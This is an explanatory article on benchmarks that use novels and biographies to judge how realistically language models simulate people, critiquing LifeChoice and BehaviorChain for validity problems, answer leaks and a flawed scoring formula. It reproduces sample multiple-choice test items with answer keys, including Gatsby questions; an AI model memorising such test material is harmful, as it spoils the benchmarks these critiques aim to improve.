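# Novels and Biographies as Ground Truth for Judging How Realistically Language Models Simulate People

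## Testing a simulated person against a person in a book

A book-based test measures how well a language model can simulate a person. The tester picks someone from a novel, biography or autobiography, tells the model about that person's character and life so far, describes a situation from the book, and asks what the person did next. An answer is correct if it matches what the person did in the book. Researchers have built several such tests since 2024, and some have treated the scores as evidence of how realistically models imitate human behavior. That interpretation is disputable, partly because novelists make up what their characters do.

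### Personas and role-playing agents

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a given text continues. To simulate a person, the user writes a prompt (the text for the model to continue) whose likeliest continuation is something the person would say or do. The prompt can include very little about the person. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) described an experiment in which a Ms. Olson judges whether a sentence is grammatical, stopped just before her answer, and had the model complete the line. They changed the title and surname to simulate other participants.

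A persona is the description of the person a model has to act as. Ms. Olson's consists of a title and a surname. At the other extreme, Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, compiled profiles of characters from television series such as *Friends* and *Breaking Bad*. The profiles averaged 3,277 tokens (words or pieces of words) and covered age, social roles and relationships. Each prompt combined an instruction on how to imitate a human being, the profile, and the task. They needed the instruction because the chat models of the time tended to introduce themselves as language models.

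A role-playing agent is a language model set up to speak and act as a given persona. According to the survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), most developers put the persona in the prompt, since this works well and needs no further training. Another survey, *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), distinguishes three kinds of persona: demographic personas describe a group, character personas describe a well-known individual, real or fictional, and individualized personas are built from one user's data. A philosophy tutor that plays Socrates has elements of all three, because it is an ancient Greek philosopher, plays a specific well-known person, and adapts to its pupil. Book-based tests nearly always use character personas, but the people who want simulations mostly want ordinary groups or private individuals.

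### What the simulations are for

Social scientists want stand-ins for human research participants, who cost money, are hard to recruit in representative groups, and sometimes never respond. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulated participants are already good enough for pilot studies, where a false lead does little harm. Aher and his co-authors had earlier used language models to simulate participants in four classic experiments. In three of them, including a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, the largest model reproduced the known human result. The fourth asked for estimates of obscure quantities, and several models, including GPT-4, were unrealistically accurate, with most of their simulated participants giving the exact melting point of aluminium.

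Others want a "digital twin" of one individual, which could answer questions or make decisions on that person's behalf. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), since revised with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, Park, Zou and colleagues had 1,052 American adults talk to an automated interviewer for about two hours each. The model then answered survey questions as each of them. Given only a person's demographics, it matched that person's answers 60.4% of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). Given the interview and the person's other survey answers, it reached 72.8%. The participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. The extra information improved the model's predictions of survey answers, but not its predictions of how the same people played economic games for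 real money.

Finally, software developers want test users. A company building an automated customer-service agent needs customers to try it on, and a second language model can play thousands of them. To check how good these simulated customers are, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in an existing test of 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared 31 simulators with them. On an index from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike, gave all their information at once, and seldom protested when the agent made a mistake, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The people were also acting, however, since they were paid volunteers with no real flights at stake.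 Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* that models now also play patients and students.

### Why a test needs ground truth, and why researchers turned to books

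If a simulated person says that aluminium melts at 660 degrees, the answer is coherent and true. Only someone who knows how people answer that question would notice that it is unrealistic. The same is true of a simulated customer who never loses patience. Fluent models easily produce plausible behaviour, so plausibility is a poor test of them. A tester needs ground truth, which is an answer the test treats as correct and uses to score the model's answer.

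The obvious source is a behavioural record, meaning data on what real people did, taken from logs, experiments or observation rather than from a storyteller's account. Examples include the transcripts of Zhou's 451 customers and the money games played by Park's participants. Such records are hard to obtain. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created *Twin-2K-500* for digital twins because they could find no public dataset that combined psychological profiles with behavioural data from a large, representative sample. They asked Americans 500 questions in four waves. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first wave, 2,058 completed the last. Those who finished spent about 2.4 hours each answering questions and were paid $37 each, or some $76,000 in all. The resulting dataset consists of questionnaires and short experiments, which provide much less information than a life history. Larger claims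 are even harder to check. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, point out that verifying a simulated response to a government policy would mean measuring the policy's effects across a whole society.

Privacy is the other obstacle. People are least willing to share the details that would make a digital copy convincing, such as messages, quarrels and debts. *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for using novels instead. *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which uses novels and biographies, cites the scarcity of real behavioural data. A novel contains a long personal history, a situation that calls for a choice, and an account of what the person chose, often with the motive. Researchers don't need to get consent for interviews, and they don't lose participants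 partway through a study.

Xu and his colleagues go further, arguing that the characters' choices in a good novel are "solid ground truth" because the author has plotted them with care and fitted them to the characters' personalities. The argument has some merit, since a question is fair only if the evidence points to the answer, and a careful author makes sure that it does. By contrast, Toubia's participants, like Park's, agreed with their own earlier answers only about 80% of the time (Toubia's team gave partial credit for near misses on numerical questions). By asking twice, both teams learned how much of a person's conduct a perfect simulator could predict. A character in a novel chooses only once, so a tester can't repeat the question two weeks later to check whether the choice was a whim.

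### A sample question

In an invented example, Agnes Rudd, fifty-eight, keeps the books for a fishing cooperative. In the first twenty chapters of her novel, she pays off her dead brother's debts, though she isn't legally obliged to, twice lets a colleague take credit for her work, and walks out of a christening rather than quarrel in public. The night before the annual meeting, she discovers that the chairman, her oldest friend, has been borrowing from the pension fund. The test question is what she does next.

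- A. She reads out the figures at the meeting.
- B. She makes up the shortfall from her own savings and tells no one.
- C. She goes to his house and gives him until morning to confess.
- D. She resigns and gives no reason.

In chapter twenty-one she goes to his house, so C is correct. The other three options are distractors, wrong answers written to look plausible. B is a good one because her brother's debts make it plausible. A model's score is the share of questions, over hundreds of characters, on which it picks what the character did in the book. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Some tests leave out the options and have the model write the action itself. Then a human reader or a second model has to judge whether the result fits.

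*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) divides existing evaluations into those that test how well models predict actions in real-world logs and those that test role-play. The question about Agnes combines features of both. It includes a persona, as a role-play test does, and has a single recorded action to predict, as a log does, although the action was recorded by a novelist.

### From mining fiction to training on it

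Researchers used fiction as a source on human behaviour before today's models existed. In *Augur*, Fast, McGrath and colleagues (2016) mined 600,000 amateur stories for everyday activities so that a phone, for example, could predict when its owner was unlikely to take a call. In 2024 Xu and colleagues used 1,462 decisions by characters in 388 novels, and in 2025 Li and colleagues used chains of ten to twenty actions. Scores have risen since. The best method of 2024 picked the character's own decision on 68% of Xu's questions, and in May 2026 Sun and colleagues reported 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a separate set-up.

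By 2026 researchers were also using literary behaviour to train models. Sun and colleagues trained a simulator on ten tasks, two of them literary. In *ACTOR*, Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer what a character did to an invented alternative. If novels mislead about human conduct, the harm is greater in training than in testing. A test built on them gives a misleading score, but a simulator trained on them may behave like someone in a novel when a hospital wants it to behave like a patient.

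### Three words for what can go wrong

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and testers of language models have borrowed their vocabulary.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If a model picks C for Agnes because C is the longest option, its score doesn't measure how well it simulates her. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it should.

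Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores agree with an independent measure of the same thing. Suppose researchers learned what five hundred real bookkeepers did on discovering a theft. If the models that scored best on novels also best predicted what the bookkeepers did, the book-based test would have criterion validity for that kind of conduct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) singles out a predictive form of criterion validity, in which the independent measure is how the system performs once it is in use.

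Representativeness is how closely a sample's make-up matches that of the population it stands for. A test whose thousand characters include sixty murderers and no delivery drivers does not represent the population of any country. The situations in a test can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not show how well it would handle larger numbers. Novelists also choose situations to suit their purposes, and Agnes makes her discovery the night before the meeting because that makes a better chapter.

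### The question

A model that answers C shows character fidelity, which is agreement with Agnes as her author wrote her. The social scientist, the owner of a digital twin and the software developer all need behavioural realism, which is agreement with what real people do in such situations. A model may achieve both if authors observe people well, but it may also achieve one without the other. Anthis and colleagues warn that models learn from what people say on the internet, which can differ from what people do in the world, and they extend the worry to published books. Any reader can find out from the novel what Agnes did, but that may not tell them what real people do.

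## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Suppose a model picks C for Agnes Rudd and does equally well on a thousand other characters. Its developers could use the score to support any of three claims:

1. The model reproduces characters as their authors wrote them.
2. The model can infer what one person will do next from that person's history.
3. The model behaves as real people do.

The first is a claim about character fidelity. The second is about predicting an individual, which is what the owner of a digital twin cares about, and the last is about behavioural realism. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the book is right by definition only for character fidelity.

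### The evidence each claim needs

Agnes exists only in her novel, so if she goes to the chairman's house in chapter twenty-one, no survey of bookkeepers could show otherwise. A tester who claims character fidelity has to make sure that the question reports the book correctly and that the model doesn't pick C for an irrelevant reason, such as its length. This claim is modest, but it is useful to a company that sells a chatbot version of Agnes to her fans. The company has no reason to mind if the model has read the novel.

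A book establishes what a character did more firmly than why they did it. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, told models what the main characters of 126 recent novels had decided and asked them to choose the motive from four options. They derived the correct answers from study guides by literary experts. Human participants who saw a profile based on the experts' description of the character chose the motive marked correct only 72.58% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 63.07% of the time. The ground truth in such a test is partly a critic's interpretation, and another critic might disagree.

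To show that a model can predict an individual, the tester has to show that it used that individual's history, and the simplest check is to remove the history. Yuan and colleagues did this with profiles that GPT-4 Turbo had written from the novels. The model chose the right motive 57.75% of the time with the whole profile and 40.90% with none of it, compared with 25% for guessing. About half of its advantage over guessing therefore didn't depend on the profile, and could have come from the wording of the options or from a general sense of why people in novels do things. Removing the account of past events lowered accuracy by nine points, while removing the description of the character's personality lowered it by less than one.

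A model that passes this check has only predicted fictional characters. The owner of a digital twin wants predictions about a living person, whose past wasn't arranged by an author. The tester would have to repeat the check with real people's histories before claiming that the model can make those predictions.

Measuring behavioural realism requires a record of what many real people did in comparable situations, because people differ. Suppose that among real bookkeepers in Agnes's position, 40% would quietly cover the loss, 35% would confront the friend in private, 15% would resign and 10% would read out the figures at the meeting. A perfectly realistic simulator would choose each response at the same rate. Suppose also that novels were perfectly true to life, so that their bookkeepers divided in the same way. The realistic simulator would then agree with the novels about 32% of the time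 (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.315). A model that always covered the loss would agree with them 40% of the time, even though 60% of real bookkeepers would do something else.

Even if novels were a perfect sample of life, counting matches with a single correct answer could rank the less realistic model first. A detailed persona reduces this problem by narrowing the range of things the person might do, but rarely to just one. To measure behavioural realism, a tester should compare how often models and people choose each option.

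### LifeChoice as a test case

Xu and colleagues built LifeChoice, the dataset of characters' decisions described earlier. They gave GPT-4 chapter summaries and character analyses that literary experts had published on the website SuperSummary. GPT-4 had to identify an important decision by each character, state the motive, and write a scenario, a question and four options. Ten students then scored each question for accuracy, logic, difficulty and fit with the character's motive, and the researchers kept those that averaged more than six points out of eight. They left out non-fiction, stories with complicated timelines, and books so popular that they were probably in models' training data. This left one decision for each of 1,462 characters.

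Their sample question concerns Jean Valjean, the former convict in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who has become a respected mayor under a new name. A court is about to convict an innocent man who looks like him. Valjean can keep silent, persuade the man to run away, go to court and reveal the truth, or look for legal loopholes that might save them both. In the novel he goes to court. In the scenario, however, Valjean has already adopted the girl Cosette, whereas in the novel he fetches her only after the trial. The model is therefore judging a slightly different situation from the one Hugo wrote, which is a problem even for a claim of character fidelity.

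GPT-4 was told to write wrong answers that the character might plausibly choose but that were "not the optimal choice". A model that knows nothing about the character could exploit this by always picking the wisest or noblest course, which would give it the right answer to the Valjean question.

Most of the novels were too long for the models of 2024, so the researchers condensed everything before the decision into a profile of under 5,000 tokens. The best existing method, which combined a description of the character with passages retrieved from the book, scored 62.92%. Their own method, CharMap, scored 67.95%. It picks out the parts of the description relevant to the situation, then uses them to find passages in the book. Models given the whole text scored lower than CharMap, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.83% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 61.14%.

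Human readers did much better. Three students read novels they had never heard of, up to the point of decision, and chose correctly 92.01% of the time. The test covered only six novels with three to five characters each, or thirty decisions at most, so the true figure could easily be ten points lower. Still, the result suggests that the books contain enough evidence for an attentive reader to pick the right option. When the students saw just the condensed profiles, they did only slightly better than GPT-4.

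Much of the gap between models and readers may therefore reflect how well models find evidence in a long text rather than how well they understand people. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, the literary scholar Elkins (2026) cites a similar weakness on NoCha, a 2024 benchmark of true and false statements about novels. Models averaged 59.8% on statements they could check with sentence-level evidence and 41.6% on those that required combining evidence from the whole book. To measure insight into people, a tester could give models and human readers the same short profile and compare their answers.

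Xu and colleagues also added the character's motive, taken from the experts' analysis, to the profile. Accuracy exceeded 80% throughout and reached about 97%. They take this as a sign that the motives are reasonable, but the motive in the Valjean example states that he "decides to turn himself in". If the other motives also give away the character's decision, the 97% measures little more than reading comprehension.

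Another of their experiments supports the claim about predicting an individual far better than the overall score does, though the sample is small. They took forty characters and gave GPT-4 more and more of the story before the decision. With only the early part, its accuracy on most characters was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it rose as GPT-4 was given more of the story. This is what we would expect from a model that uses a person's history.

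The results by genre count against any claim of behavioural realism. Accuracy was high for science fiction, fantasy and romance, and low for crime and mystery. Xu and colleagues suggest that characters in the easier genres are often stylized or follow familiar archetypes. If so, the model did best where the characters were least like ordinary people, and a higher score might only mean that it had learned literary conventions better.

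The LifeChoice researchers call characters' choices "solid ground truth", but they also write that choices in a book can be illogical because an author designed the storyline. They propose a version of LifeChoice based on real people, whose behaviour, they say, doesn't have this problem. If the score is meant to show character fidelity, an illogical choice doesn't matter, since it is still what the character did. It does make the question unfair if the score is meant to show how well a model predicts an individual. For behavioural realism, the researchers seem to have the contrast backwards, because real people are often inconsistent, as Park's participants were in their survey answers, and may be less logical than a novelist's characters.

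### Whether careful plotting helps

The case for "solid ground truth" relies on authors preparing readers for a character's decisions. LifeChoice strengthens this effect because Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to choose only decisions that earlier text explains, and to leave out those whose reasons emerge later.

Novelists plant clues to their characters' decisions. These clues are useful in a reasoning exercise, since a detective puzzle can't be solved without them. But most of what happened in a real bookkeeper's first fifty-eight years has no bearing on what she does about the pension fund, and her decision may depend on a headache or a telephone call that no biographer would mention. A test made up only of decisions that the text prepares the reader for will exaggerate how predictable people are.

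Aristotle recommended this kind of tidying in the *Poetics*, his treatise on tragedy and epic. He observed that the countless incidents in one man's life don't form a single story, and he praised Homer for leaving out of the *Odyssey* events that had no necessary or probable connection, such as the wound Odysseus received on Parnassus. He also wanted characters to be consistent, and even an inconsistent person to be "consistently inconsistent". His example of failure is Euripides' Iphigenia, who begs for her life and later is nothing like the girl who begged. A real girl might well change in that way, and a record of real behaviour would include the change.

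Careful plotting can also make a decision harder to predict. Elkins argues that fiction depends on "narrative causation", meaning that events must feel surprising when they happen and inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet is shocked to discover that she has misjudged Darcy and Wickham. Readers notice only in retrospect how many hints Jane Austen gave them about Wickham's evasiveness. Aristotle had a similar ideal, that events should surprise the audience and yet follow from one another.

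If Elkins is right, the clues may look obvious only to someone who knows the ending, as did the study-guide writers and GPT-4, which wrote the questions from their summaries. The students' 92% suggests that most LifeChoice decisions were not so well hidden, at least from readers choosing among four options. The low scores on crime and mystery, whose authors conceal things on purpose, fit Elkins's account. To make the questions fair, a tester could try them on people who haven't read the ending and drop any that most of them get wrong.

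### What fiction can be evidence of

Critics and philosophers have long disagreed about whether fiction can teach anyone how real people behave. The oldest argument that it can is also from the *Poetics*. Aristotle says that a historian relates what has happened, such as what the Athenian general Alcibiades did or suffered, while a poet relates what may happen, meaning how a certain type of person would speak or act "according to the law of probability or necessity". He concluded that poetry is more philosophical than history because it deals with universals. If he was right, a tester might learn more about human nature from a novel than from a biography, which is full of accidental details.

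Aristotle's other remarks weaken the argument. He advised poets to prefer "probable impossibilities to improbable possibilities", which puts convincing the audience ahead of showing what could actually happen. He also wrote that tragedy represents people as better than they are in life and comedy as worse. If so, a test built on either would be skewed. He quoted the playwright Agathon's remark that it is probable that many things should happen contrary to probability. Records of real behaviour contain many such things, but Aristotle wanted poets to leave them out.

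The philosopher David Lewis (1978) argued in *Truth in Fiction* that a statement about a character often carries an unspoken prefix, "in such-and-such fiction". He proposed considering the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. If the statement holds in those that differ least from our own world, it is true in the fiction. This explains how readers fill the gaps in a story. Agnes's author never mentions that she has a liver, but it is true in the novel that she does, because people have livers in the worlds most like ours. The definition lets readers use facts about the real world to fill in a story, but it doesn't justify drawing conclusions about the real world from the story.

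Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) retells a puzzle that Lewis discussed. Sherlock Holmes solves a murder by concluding that a snake climbed a rope, but one commentator identified the snake as a Russell's viper, which can't climb ropes. Lewis replied that Holmes may simply have been wrong, since the story never quite confirms his conclusion. For people writing test questions, this means that even a claim of character fidelity is safe only when the book establishes the fact, rather than reporting what a character believes. Nobody would consult a detective story to settle a question about snakes, but a tester who drops Lewis's prefix from "in the novel, Agnes went to his house" similarly uses fiction as evidence about real people.

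Lewis also offered a second version of his definition, which replaces our world with the world as the author's community believed it to be. If that community held a mistaken theory of what thieves or widows are like, a character's conduct could follow from the mistake, and a test based on this version would still count the conduct as correct.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, described several ways in which fiction can serve the truth. Readers can learn from a well-informed novelist if they share an understanding that the novel won't depart from the truth on general matters. A story can show that something is possible. Lewis couldn't tell whether a beggar could be dignified, and thought that a sufficiently detailed story about a dignified beggar would prove it. A story can also put into words something that readers have never noticed, despite having plenty of evidence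 for it. Agnes's novel might show that a loyal and scrupulous woman could give a thief until morning to confess, but it can't show how often such women do.

Lewis wrote that fiction "cannot take the place of nonfictional evidence" and that it can spread error, because the author may be mistaken or may want to deceive. He also warned that readers who have stored up misleading evidence may believe a falsehood as soon as someone states it. A language model trained on thousands of novels could have the same problem. If guilty people confess more often in novels than in life, the model will predict too many confessions, and a test based on novels will score those predictions as correct. The model and the test would share an error from the same source, so their agreement would be little evidence that the model simulates people realistically.

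*The Rise of Fictionality* (Gallagher, 2006) traces how novels came to make general claims about people. In the early eighteenth century, English readers generally took a believable story to be either fact or a lie, and Daniel Defoe insisted that *Robinson Crusoe* was true. By the middle of the century, novelists were openly writing about "nobody in particular". The names in their books referred to no actual person, so nobody could check what the books said about them. The novelists claimed instead to describe people in general. Henry Fielding wrote that he described "not an individual, but a species".

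Fielding's claim would suit a tester who wants behavioural realism, but Gallagher points out that the more detail a novelist gave about a character, the harder it was to see that character as typical of anything. When the Swiss writer Albrecht von Haller complained that the villain of Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa* was improbably detestable, Richardson defended the character by citing his particular circumstances. Book-based tests have the same problem. Twenty chapters about Agnes make it possible to predict what she will do, but they also make her so particular that her choice reveals little about other bookkeepers. The detail that makes a book good for testing predictions about an individual may therefore make it poor for testing behavioural realism.

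### The reply that fiction communicates about the world

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, compare Gallagher's account with a newer one by the literary theorists James Phelan and Richard Walsh. As they describe it, Gallagher's reader speculates about what characters will do, for pleasure and without risk, and gains nothing beyond that private experience. A book-based test puts the model in this reader's position. Phelan objects that readers respond to characters as "autonomous somebodies" pursuing their own ends, while remaining aware that an author invented them for a purpose. Readers therefore ask why the author made the characters act as they do, and the answer may concern the real world. Walsh also regards fiction as a way of communicating and sees no need to separate it from reality.

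Walsh, in *Rhetoric, Communication, Fiction*, accepts Phelan's principle that narrative is "not a structure but an action" but rejects a central part of his model of how narrative communication works. In the slides for *Fictional Characters Are Synthetic Constructs*, Phelan (2024) grants that everyone knows characters are artificial but suggests that we shouldn't stop there. His example is "Worms", a Roddy Doyle story set in Dublin during the pandemic. Joe and Thelma, a long-married and long-estranged couple, grow close again through the songs that get stuck in their heads.

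If fiction is communication, then a story is a kind of testimony, and its value depends on what the author knows and wants to convey. Doyle may well be telling readers something true about marriage and lockdown, but a reader who wondered how many estranged couples reconciled in 2020 would need a survey. A multiple-choice test also leaves out most of what the author was communicating, since it records what the character did but not why the author had the character do it. Hugo may have made Valjean confess to show what conscience demands, because most men in his position would keep quiet. Treating the confession as evidence of how former convicts behave would then misunderstand Hugo. Phelan and Walsh give readers good reasons to take novels seriously as comments on life, but their theory doesn't show that novels record how people behave.

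The two approaches also differ on borderline cases. Ryan's *Gradual or Binary?* uses works that mix fact and invention, such as Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, to compare possible-worlds theories, such as Lewis's, with the rhetorical theory of Phelan and Walsh. Possible-worlds theories divide texts into fiction and non-fiction, while the rhetorical theory treats the distinction as partly a matter of degree. A tester can't rely on either to sort the evidence. Capote's book is about a real murder, but the tester still needs to check each act in it against other sources before scoring it as something a real person did.

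### Fiction as a model of motive, error and hidden information

New arguments for fiction have appeared in 2026, now that developers use books to train models. Elkins proposes that novels are unusually dense in several things that other texts tend to leave out. Novels trace how a feeling leads to an action and then to its social consequences. They show people discovering that they were wrong, whereas non-fiction often presents only the final conclusion. They also contain many characters who each know only part of what the others think, and conversations in which people avoid saying what they mean.

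These are advantages over most behavioural records. An employer's files might record only the date a bookkeeper resigned, whereas a novel can also include her dread of a public scene and her mistaken belief that the chairman's wife was in on the theft. Predicting an individual requires reasoning about motives, mistakes and secrets, and novels offer plenty of practice. The argument therefore supports using books to test that kind of reasoning.

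This argument gives less support to behavioural realism, because Elkins is writing about how densely novels portray these things, not how accurately. A novel can portray many motives in detail and still get them wrong. Elkins is also careful about the evidence. Meta accepted considerable legal risk to train its models on pirated books, which suggests that it valued them. But about two thirds of the titles in one of the collections were non-fiction, and nothing in the court records shows that the novels in particular helped. Ethnographies and diplomatic letters share some of novels' qualities. Elkins even doubts that the causes and effects in historical writing would be enough to model causation in a plot, which suggests that plots don't work as life does.

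Roland and So studied how novels affect a model by comparing two versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. One was trained on Wikipedia alone, and the other on Wikipedia and about seven thousand novels. They conclude that fiction matters most for how a model generates characters, because it teaches the model to invent plausible people. Later models were trained on far more text of other kinds, so the effect may be weaker in them. But if some of it remains, novelists partly shape how a model portrays people, and a tester needs evidence from sources other than novels to check whether that portrayal is accurate.

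## Turning a book into test questions

To turn a novel into multiple-choice questions, someone has to choose which of a character's acts to ask about, describe the situation without giving away the answer, and write the wrong options. BehaviorChain, the benchmark that Li and colleagues made from novels and biographies, shows how much a question can end up differing from its book. It covers 15,846 acts by 1,001 people, one person per book, and is more than ten times the size of LifeChoice.

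Each person has a chain of 10 to 20 questions in story order. For each question, the model being tested receives a profile of the person, summaries of the earlier chapters, and an account of the earlier steps in the chain, including what the person did at each one. It then reads a new situation and picks what the person did next from four options. Language models wrote nearly all of this material. The researchers published the instructions they gave those models, so anyone can trace how a question and its answer were produced from the book.

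### From the chapter to the answer key

The profile and the chapter summaries come from the study-guide website SuperSummary, not from the books themselves. The published example is Jay Gatsby, who hopes to win back Daisy Buchanan in F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*. His questions begin in chapter seven, but the profile given to the model already mentions his later "downfall", presumably because a study guide covers the whole book. The profile also gives him a brief romantic interest in the golfer Jordan Baker. This looks like a mistake, because in the chapter summaries supplied with the profile, her romance is with Nick Carraway, the narrator.

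To find acts to ask about, the researchers took consecutive chapters from the second half of each book, where there is already a long history to draw on. They preferred chapters that mention the person's name most often, which leaves out scenes where the person stays in the background. They cut the chosen chapters into equal parts and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract one act from each. They told it to choose the most important act, one that moved the story along or revealed character or emotion, and to describe it in its own words. The correct answers therefore depend on Claude's selection of what mattered in each passage. Claude also summarised what had happened since the previous act, stopping just before the new one.

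Automatic checks then compared each act with the one before and tested whether it was meaningful. When an act failed, the program discarded it, joined that part of the chapter to the next part and tried again, so uneventful stretches added no acts of their own to the chain.

Claude edited the situation once more to remove hints. It had to delete anything that suggested the coming act or its consequences, along with every mention of the person's feelings and inner conflicts, which a reader of the novel would have had as evidence. It also had to move any surrounding circumstances from the description of the act into the situation.

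OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o wrote the distractors. Its prompt contained the situation and the correct act, but not the profile or the history. The model had to name the personality trait the act reflected, then write three things that people with different traits would do. This guarantees only that the distractors differ from that one act. Li and colleagues argue that it guarantees the book's answer is the best one, but a person can be bold in one scene and timid in the next. In one question, a distractor has Gatsby fidgeting and avoiding people's eyes, although the summary of chapter five describes him as clearly anxious when he meets Daisy again.

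The researchers reviewed the distractors for nearly 400 acts, about 2.5% of the total, and found that they differed from the correct answers and reflected other traits. They don't report asking whether the character might have done those things anyway. A model screened the acts themselves and removed 9.84%, and pairs of students removed another 5.54%. The students agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Under their guidelines, they were to remove looking, nodding, sitting down, routine chores and whatever anyone in that culture would do by default. This makes sense for a test of character fidelity, but it is a poor basis for a claim of behavioural realism, because routine and default behaviour fills most of a real person's day.

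The students judged whether each act was meaningful and whether it followed logically from the situation. Neither task required them to open the book.

### The crimson carpet

In the second Gatsby question, Nick and Gatsby arrive at the Buchanans' house on a very hot day and join Daisy and Jordan in the salon. Tom, who has been arguing on the telephone in the hall, comes in and greets Gatsby with concealed dislike. The description then ends with the remark that the room had a crimson carpet. The options, slightly shortened, are these:

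- A. Gatsby stands in the middle of the crimson carpet and looks around, fascinated.
- B. He strides up to Tom, shakes his hand firmly and comments on the weather.
- C. He fidgets with his jacket and avoids everyone's eyes.
- D. He crosses his arms, glares at Tom and answers curtly.

A reader can tell that the answer is A without knowing anything about Gatsby, because only A mentions the carpet and the carpet has no other role in the description. The sentence about the carpet was probably added to follow the rule about moving circumstances into the situation, which was meant to make the question fair, since a diagram in the same paper shows the question without that sentence.

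Comparing the question with the novel reveals a second fault. In Fitzgerald's *Chapter VII* (2021 online edition), Gatsby looks around the room while Tom is still on the telephone, and only then does Tom come in and hold out his hand. The question asks what Gatsby did after the greeting, but the answer key gives something he did before it. Fitzgerald doesn't describe Gatsby's response. Most readers would assume that he shook Tom's hand, which is closest to B, so a model that reasoned well about the scene could be marked wrong.

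The question before it has the same problem. The situation ends with Nick on the train to the Buchanans' house, and the correct answer is Gatsby's telephone call inviting him there a day earlier. The wording of the sixth question confuses two cars. In the novel, Tom proposes driving Gatsby's car into town, and Gatsby objects that it is low on petrol. The test describes this only as Tom suggesting taking "his car", and ChatGPT-4o evidently took this to mean Tom's, because in one distractor Gatsby agrees that Tom's car would be a good choice.

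At least three of the fifteen published Gatsby questions misreport or blur what happens in the book. We can't tell from a single chain how common such errors are in the other thousand. They would matter even to a tester who claims only to measure how faithfully a model portrays a character. Someone checking the questions against the novel could have caught all three in a few minutes.

### Checking for leaks

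A question leaks when a model can find the answer from clues that have nothing to do with the person. The carpet leaks the answer through the situation, but the options can leak it too. In four of the fifteen Gatsby questions, the correct option is in the past tense and all three distractors are in the present tense or describe what Gatsby "would" do. Someone who had never heard of Gatsby but noticed the tenses would get those four right and guess about a quarter of the other eleven correctly, scoring about 45%. GPT-4o scored 51.5% on BehaviorChain's fictional characters.

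Distractors can also reveal the right answer by negating it. In the question where Gatsby looks out over the water from Tom's veranda, the correct answer is that he points to his house. Two of the wrong options specify that he doesn't mention his house or draw attention to it, even though nothing in the situation has brought it up.

The check for leaks is cheap. A tester runs the same questions several times with different amounts of information:

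1. the four options alone
2. the options and the last sentence of the situation
3. the options and the whole situation, but no profile or history
4. everything

If the model had no clues in the first run, it would score about 25%. Any score above that comes from the options, either through flaws such as mismatched tenses or through a general sense of what people tend to do. A jump in the second run suggests a problem like the carpet, but sometimes the last sentence is just the event the person is responding to, so someone has to read the questions to tell which it is. Only the difference between the third and fourth runs shows how much knowing the person improved the model's score.

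High scores without the question are common in other multiple-choice tests. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites a result of up to 70% on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest of four continuations of an everyday scene. In its own experiment, on a test of questions about images with ten options each, a model scored 51% without the image or the question. The paper suggests that the problem is getting worse as more tests use options written by language models, which is a concern for book-based tests because nearly all of them use such options. It adds that a model able to exploit clues in the options may not do so when it has the full question.

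To find the faulty questions, a tester can follow *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that gives three strong models only the answer options, without the question. It uses the majority result because any single model's results are noisy. The tester can then rewrite or drop the questions that most of the models get right. Li and colleagues don't report an options-only score for BehaviorChain, so readers can't tell how much of any model's result depends on leaks.

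### Scoring a chain

BehaviorChain has two scores, which Li and colleagues called average accuracy and chain accuracy in the first version of their paper. Average accuracy is the share of a chain's questions that the model answers correctly. Chain accuracy should reward unbroken runs of correct answers, because a digital twin that gets every third decision wrong will soon diverge from the person it simulates.

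The formula in the paper doesn't do this. It adds up the lengths of all the runs and divides by 1 + 2 + … + *n*, where *n* is the number of questions in the chain. The run lengths always add up to the number of correct answers, however those answers are arranged. A perfect chain scores *n* divided by *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 2/(*n* + 1), so a model that answered all ten questions in a chain correctly would score 0.18.

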